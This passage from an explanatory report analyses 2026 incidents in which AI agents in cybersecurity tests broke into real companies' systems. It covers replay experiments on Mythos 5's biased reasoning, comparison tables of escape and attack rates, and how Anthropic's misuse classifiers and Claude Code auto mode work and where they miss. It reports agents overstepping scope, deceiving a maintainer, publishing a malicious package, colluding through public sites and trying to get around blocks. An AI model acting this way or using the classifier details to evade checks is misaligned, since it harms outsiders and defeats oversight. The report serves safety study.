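Anthropic replayed two moments, shortly before and during the model's decision to upload the package, adding details such as genuine security certificates to make the environment look more real. At the second moment, the added details raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

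The model abandoned its original upload route in every replay only when the researchers added an unambiguous line saying that the server was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of replays with that line, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

AISI ran a similar test on the attack against the GitHub maintainer. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so the program running the model periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues produced such a summary when the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up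 to 50 turns, while another model generated fake results for its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

Mythos 5 resumed the task and continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. It did so even though, after about four additions, most of its answers to researchers' direct questions stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary saying not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, 95% Wilson interval 4–30%). AISI points out that an operator would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

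Anthropic stopped the upload with one clear line about reality, while AISI's 16 additions did not stop the GitHub attack. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model received, before the model had committed to the plan. AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work, when the agent was ready to submit the code. That explanation would fit how reminders faded in Anthropic's tests, but nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

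### Honest confusion or biased reasoning?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September, it had conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now attributes the conduct to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

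AISI's view changed in a similar direction. In August it described the evidence about what the agent had understood as a "mixed picture", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which is very similar to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

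Clear labels and accurate prompts should correct an agent that is honestly confused, but an agent whose reasoning favours whatever lets the task continue may find reasons to dismiss the labels.

Anthropic's evidence for bias includes a comparison of how Mythos 5 interpreted the same results during the PyPI incident and in isolation. Separate copies of the model, shown each result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access. That prompt gave the model a legitimate reason, at least at first, to lean towards thinking it was in a simulation.

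The reasons that Mythos 5 gave to AISI are harder to excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the tested models' responses. In the most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign of a staged target, but any developer who uses such an assistant might have one. In 34% of responses, the model argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

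All the invalid arguments AISI found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some one-sidedness is expected, since the maintainer was real and there were sound reasons for saying so. But Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

The model's answers also changed with how researchers asked. In Anthropic's replays, it acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when researchers said the operators would not read the answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

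It is much less clear whether the model in some sense knew that the targets were real. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words to examine 234 actions for which the model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. For 44 of them, the tools' output described the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the output is sometimes made up. It also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

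AISI's finding that models attack while acknowledging harm also depends partly on which question researchers asked. Six of the seven models in its main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

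Honest confusion explains more of the research model's conduct. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong answer. When researchers later suggested that it had been biased, it agreed at least in part every time. When they replayed the episode and inserted a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning, it backed off every time. But it had also read the evidence selectively. It treated 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy put the figure at 66%.

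The evidence favours biased reasoning as the explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, at least in the sense that its conclusions depended on what would let it continue. Better labels would probably have helped the research model more. Opus 4.7 had not been confused about whether its target was real, so it needed a statement of what it was permitted to do.

### Do newer models behave better?

On 23 October, Anthropic published its replays of the GitHub attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% describes what the model tends to do once it has reached that point, not the chance that it will attack someone in an ordinary exercise. Mythos 5 attempted the attack in only one of its 43 original runs.

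Replays are also an awkward way to compare models, because all but one have to continue from another model's decisions. In Anthropic's September replays, Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step every time when it continued from the moment Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI plan, but it almost never declined when it continued from a similar moment in the research model's run.

Both organisations therefore also built full simulations. Anthropic used a hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Another model, acting as an auditor, simulated the environment and tried to draw out misconduct. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of tasks, in ordinary software and data work, required the agent to probe or break out of its sandbox. AISI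 wrote 100 hacking scenarios, each beginning with a summary of earlier failures, and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It ran the models with their misuse classifiers switched off.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape in Anthropic's tasks | Attempted delivery of malicious code in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
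| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 32% |

Mythos 5 does unusually badly, and the newer Anthropic models do much better. But they don't clearly improve on the older ones in the hacking task, where Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking, because the results depend on details of the auditor.

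A low rate can also hide a willingness to attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but in its written reasoning it mainly cited practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did the same in the runs where they held back. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Models that hold back because an attack is difficult could become more dangerous as they become more capable.

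AISI first reported the GPT-6 Astra result in September, with figures of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Those figures are close to the ones AISI gave in October. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its own alignment tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less readily overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings could be true, because a model can improve on average and still do worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

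In 89% of AISI's runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks may therefore be ones it would carry out only in a simulation, although they still went outside the scope it had been given.

Simulations can also understate misbehaviour, because a model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less often, raised it much more. AISI says it cannot tell how much of their improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Neither set of simulations can show how often agents face an impossible task and ambiguous permission in real work.

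Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend taking bad conduct in a simulation seriously even when the model says the situation isn't real. In every run of Anthropic's hacking task that included a severely harmful action, the model regarded the situation as fake in some way. The models in the real incidents often said the same about real targets. An agent that is willing to attack whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is safe only if it can reliably recognize real targets.

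### Training models to accept failure

Models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If a task is faulty, a model may earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main cause of the differences in its sandbox tests.

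Some experimental evidence links reward hacking to attacks on outsiders. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit faulty tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

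The origin of Mythos 5's bias is less certain, and Anthropic has not identified a single root cause. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest conduct by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, and the model guessed passwords or invented data instead. But these justifications became less common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded them.

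Anthropic had a possible remedy before it released Mythos 5. It had built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded models only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there were signs that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released that version. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

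A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with the extra training about 2.8.

Both versions started from the same copy, so this is more direct evidence that training can help than a comparison between different models would be. But another model assigned the scores, Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and the scale measures reasoning rather than how often an agent attacks. Anthropic has since expanded this kind of training and added an impossible hacking task to its pre-release tests. If the training and the tests are too similar, a model could learn to accept failure in exercises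 like these but still press on in a real task that looks different.

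## What do provider classifiers stop, and what changes when they are removed?

A misuse classifier blocks some harmful behavior without changing the model's tendencies, so it can still help when training has failed to correct them. The classifier runs separately from the model on the provider's servers, so testers such as AISI can have it switched off without changing the model.

### From prompt to block

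*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier, itself a language model, first reads the user's prompt. If the prompt passes, the protected model starts to answer, and the classifier checks the answer alongside the prompt, in small batches as the answer appears. Reading both matters because an answer can look innocent without the question.

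Each check scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of a collection of chatbot conversations.

Anthropic set the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 more cautiously. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as breaking into a system during an authorised security test, because it can't yet tell well enough who is asking. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly reachable systems, and "benign use" includes fixing known flaws. The classifiers block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin" against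 letting something worse through.

What happens to a flagged request depends on the product. When one of Fable 5's biology classifiers fires, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Anthropic explains that requests flagged on Opus 5 go to a less capable model, or the conversation pauses if the user has turned switching off. A program that calls Fable 5 directly gets a reply marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber". If the program's developer has listed fallback models, Anthropic's servers try those first.

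A classifier flag does not necessarily end an agent's run. Another model may take over the task halfway through, although it can also refuse.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the protected model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

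Later designs screen everything with a cheap check and pass only the doubtful cases to a stronger one. Because the first check escalates cases instead of refusing them, it can be oversensitive without users noticing. In the latest version it is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. If *ψ* stands for those numbers at one point in the text, the probe calculates

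*z* = *W* · *ψ* + *b*, and from it a probability of harm *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)),

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The system averages the scores over neighbouring pieces of text, so one odd word can't trigger it. When the averaged score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

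If the probe gives a score of 2 (an 88% probability of harm) and the stronger classifier gives −3 (5%), the combined score is −0.25 (about 44%). That is half the probe's estimate but still well above the stronger classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this system by scoring a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. They also paid people to attack four versions of the system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

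| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break is much weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. With one discovery, the usual 95% interval for rare events includes true rates up to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the rate in the first row.

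OpenAI also uses layers, but its first check identifies the conversation's topic, such as biology, so a student's harmless biology question would go on to the second check. Anthropic instead trained its probe to pick out harmful exchanges.

These results concern weapons, and the low refusal rate may not carry over to cybersecurity. Few people need detailed help with nerve agents for their work, but security professionals break into systems every day with the owner's permission.

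### Where a misuse classifier helps against an agent

Fable 5's prohibited uses include malware development and supply-chain compromise, and its classifiers should respond to either, whether the user or the model initiates it. Mythos 5 attempted both against the GitHub project. Anthropic tested its cyber classifiers on recordings of three of its own incidents, and the results suggest they would have blocked all three.

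But in the same list, Anthropic places social engineering without malware, CAPTCHA solving and automated purchases outside the scope of these classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of these. In AISI's exercise, agents invented a reviewer and got past CAPTCHAs. A cyber classifier built to that list could have stopped those runs only by detecting their attack code, and it might not have triggered at all for an agent that deceived someone without writing such code.

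Ordinary damage is even harder to catch. An unwanted purchase looks like any other purchase, and deleting records is a routine part of running a database. Anthropic classes general IT and cloud administration as benign, so its cyber classifiers should let routine deletion commands through. A deletion is harmful or harmless depending on whose data it is and whether the owner wanted it gone, and the command doesn't contain that information.

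An action classifier compares each step with what the user asked for before the step runs. It can therefore block a harmless-looking deletion that nobody requested, and allow an alarming command if the user clearly asked for it.

### How auto mode decides

The best-documented action classifier is the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Some users turned off every check to avoid the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a compromise in which a classifier makes most of these decisions.

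Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because version control records them for the user to inspect. All other actions go to the classifier, including operating system commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its actions, which is a sensible precaution because Mythos 5 readily found reasons to continue. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file might contain instructions meant to hijack the classifier. As a result, the classifier loses some context. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

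A first stage then answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. More than 20 default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, skipping reviews, and interfering with other people's work. Users can add their own rules and list the systems they trust.

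The instructions deliberately define consent narrowly. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission. Under that rule, the man who asked whether his agent could move him up a waitlist had not authorised it to cancel anyone's booking. In a similar example from Anthropic's own records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else.

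When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

Since March, Anthropic has added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. One example is sending secrets to an outside service. Anthropic has also given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment. For example, the system checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent publishes code there.

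### How often auto mode is wrong

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it allowed, has varied enormously from test to test:

| Dangerous actions tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
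| 1,053 planted commands in a user study | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping at Anthropic | 17% |
| Ambiguous administration tasks, only actions the classifier judged | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous administration tasks, all actions | 81% |

The last two figures come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Of the 253 actions agents took that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Agents often made such edits when the command they expected to use was missing, so they could do the same damage unchecked. Auto mode also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged.

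Ji and colleagues designed their tasks to be hard, and they point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The pattern in the table is still believable, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such a classifier should catch plainly wrong actions but often miss those that the user's words could be stretched to cover. Agents that overstep while trying to help often take actions of the second kind.

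Anthropic's 17% is also uncertain, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 9% to 30%.

A command can do harm even when the user has authorised that exact command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples of such commands that auto mode allowed. In one, a user told the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a requested database update also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative runs the command in a sandbox first and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

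The report raised the cost of approval from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents per task and barely changed the typical delay of about three seconds. But a rehearsal can only reveal effects that the sandbox reproduces, so it should work better for changes to a local database than for emails or payments.

Users might still stop fewer dangerous commands than the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones. The testers refused the dangerous request 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

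The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

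The comparison supports using auto mode to replace people who approve requests out of habit, but it gives little reason to replace a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of a classifier's alarms could be false, because dangerous actions may be much rarer than that. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, 100 are dangerous, and a classifier with auto mode's published rates blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000, so only about 2% of the actions it blocks are dangerous.

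In general, if *π* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With auto mode's rates, false alarms outnumber real ones whenever fewer than about one action in 200 is dangerous. The first stage on its own catches more (93.4% of the 52 real cases) but has a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, so its alarms are even less reliable:

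| Dangerous actions | Real alarms, both stages | Real alarms, first stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

A classifier can be useful even if most of its blocks are false alarms. If an unnecessary block does harm *C* and a missed dangerous action does harm *H*, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). When a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary block, the classifier should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and nearly all its blocks near that threshold will be mistakes.

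If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, using the first stage without the second would catch about ten more dangerous actions per million but block about 81,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 7,800 extra false alarms for each extra catch. That might be worthwhile for commands that could destroy a company's only copy of its data, but hardly for every command an agent runs. A single threshold for all actions is therefore a poor design, and hard denies are one way to be stricter where a mistake can't be undone.

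Much also depends on whether a false alarm ends the run. If every false alarm did, and false alarms were independent, only about 13% of runs with 500 harmless actions would finish. Auto mode lets the agent continue after a false alarm, so the same run would have about two unnecessary blocks on average.

Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get past the classifier. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of going through, 43% of agents that kept trying would succeed before a third block stopped them. The true figure may be lower, because similar attempts probably get similar verdicts. In a few replays, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode's blocks.

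A cyber evaluation has the opposite problem, because actions that look dangerous are common. When Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers over the agents' actions in three of its incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the agent had reached the internet. An alarm in such an exercise mostly shows that the agent is doing the assigned task. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this, because an attack on the practice target and an attack on an outsider's system can produce the same score.

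### Who runs models without the filters?

Evaluators are one group that uses models without provider classifiers. AISI and other outside testers do this, and Anthropic leaves both its cyber classifiers and auto mode out of its own cyber evaluations because they would flag too much.

Security professionals can also get weaker blocking on Anthropic's most capable models, through its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only the first, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for the third. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have suitable security controls. Anthropic may refuse organisations whose main business isn't defence against cyberattacks, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence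 or law enforcement customers. The program includes Mythos 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that this model went only to vetted partners when it came out in September.

Developers also run unreleased models internally, for research and training. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intends, which implies that such accidents had been possible.

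If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who runs this open-weight model on their own computer can do so without the developer's classifiers, because the exchanges don't pass through the developer's servers. The user can install other classifiers, but can remove them just as easily. Vetting and conditions of access don't work here either, because the developer can't withdraw access.

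### Is it right to remove them?

Security teams have a good case for access. Anthropic lists reverse-engineering malware as a benign use, but warns on its verification page that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Attackers who use another tool avoid these interruptions, so a filter that is strict with everyone can hinder defenders more than attackers.

Evaluators' main argument for removing classifiers is that a filtered test underestimates what a model can do. AISI's incident suggests that filtering can also hide what a model is willing to do. Classifiers that work like Fable 5's would probably have ended the runs early, since they react even to the description of an offensive exercise. AISI would then have learned nothing about Mythos 5's willingness to deceive a maintainer, which could have been discovered somewhere with fewer people prepared to deal with it.

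Anthropic observes, however, that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to lead agents to overstep their limits. They reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times, so even a small rate of overstepping would produce incidents. Switching the classifiers off also removes protection for everyone, although the tester only needs it lifted for the practice target.

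On balance, the case for unfiltered testing is strong as long as the test can't reach anyone outside it. The benefits come from letting the model attack the test range freely, which doesn't require letting it attack outside systems such as GitHub. Vetting customers is weaker protection against agents that act on their own. It can establish that a security team is honest, but the team's agent may still leave its task, as AISI's did.

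### What should take their place?

Neither type of classifier fits a cyber evaluation well, so whatever replaces them has to separate what belongs to the exercise from what doesn't. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them itself.

By default, each evaluation must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester must verify this beforehand. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope.

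Before a run, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it, instructing it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should do this offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution.

Every prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, as it did in Anthropic's incidents, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies. During the run, a monitor that has been given the scope must follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must alert a person and end the exercise if the agent exceeds that scope.

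AISI has announced similar changes. It will require a justification each time it grants internet access, watch evaluations as they run, and check that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

These measures closely match the weaknesses in the 2026 incidents, and they let testers measure a model's full ability on permitted targets. Anthropic has not yet reported how well partners carry them out. The measures also don't cover everyone who works without the filters. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing equivalent practices for organisations with access to Mythos 5.

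Anthropic normally requires data retention for members of the verification programme so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations with an existing exemption can take part without any retention for now, so Anthropic cannot review what their agents did. Those organisations need to keep their own records and set their own limits on what an agent can reach, because Anthropic does not block the agents' actions or keep records of them.

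## What does network access add, and how can it be limited?

An agent's network connection determines whom it can harm. On a sealed network, an agent that exceeds its limits can damage little beyond the practice machines. With an open connection, the same agent could damage other people's systems across the internet, and only its own judgement and their defences could prevent it.

### What an agent can use on the open internet

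The internet gives an agent real targets and much of what it needs to attack them. Many services let anyone open an account, which an agent can use to publish files or write to strangers. Public code repositories contain passwords and keys that developers left by mistake, and Google's Gemini used such credentials to get into two organisations' systems. An agent can also reach people, such as the maintainer AISI's agent tried to deceive, and automated systems that respond without human review.

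Public websites also let agents leave messages for one another. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that one of AISI's agents posted on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 looked for a public website where it could leave material for another machine in the exercise to collect.

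### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its cyber evaluations, and it halted the evaluations the same day when it saw signs that its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

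Irregular built all the exercises involved. The agent was told in each prompt that it had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false.

The fourth incident was the earliest, in January. An early version of Opus 4.6, which had cut off its own target and could not quit, found a route to the internet and entered an unrelated third party's machine. It used a password from a file on that machine to take administrator control. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent used up its token budget.

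Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs, after failing to get what it needed from a fictional company with nearly the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded every user's email address, read private data and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. Across the four runs, it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In July, Anthropic considered this incident to have had the most serious impact of the three it had found.

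After the exercise shut down the model's target, the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and mistook some neighbouring machines for those of other competitors. It broke into several, downloaded files and installed a script that let it control one of them remotely. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped. It had taken more than 450 actions since it began breaking into the machines, and Anthropic's replays suggest that it stopped by luck.

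Mythos 5 spent far longer preparing its attack. It had found a document inside the exercise telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, so that the fictional company's systems would install it. It needed an email address to create a PyPI account, and most email providers required a phone number. The agent tried to buy a number with payment credentials and cryptocurrency it had looked for online. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

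Mythos 5 published the package more than 1,300 actions after settling on its plan. PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

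Mythos 5 had no information that this security company existed when it published the package. The harm reached the company through a public service, so blocking the upload would have protected it, but a list of forbidden targets would not have.

The agents in the three July cases used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not need to break out of anything. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. The models' conduct was a separate failure, but without the network connection it would have affected only practice systems.

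Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the attacks. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Raftari concludes that a clean audit means little unless the organisation can show that the audit covered everything.

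Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes another undetected serious case at Anthropic less likely, although the company used its own model to check its models.

### One testing firm, four developers

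Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also reached real systems during tests at Irregular. According to OpenAI (2026), its model exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI published this account on 4 August, six days after learning of the case, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

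Much less is public about Meta's case. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reports, based on unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the internal systems of the company it breached. In the statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed only that a misconfiguration at Irregular gave a model internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague in an NPR report, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

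Google's case took place in May but did not become public until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up* (2026) adds that Gemini entered one system by repeatedly guessing the password. Raftari notes that Google reportedly made no announcement at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. Google's assurance that Gemini stopped in all three instances is hard to check because Google has not published logs or named the version of the model.

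Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the testing firm had designed an exercise to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. The instructions also gave the internal addresses for the practice target, and in most runs the model stayed there. Models went to the real site in a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of turns.

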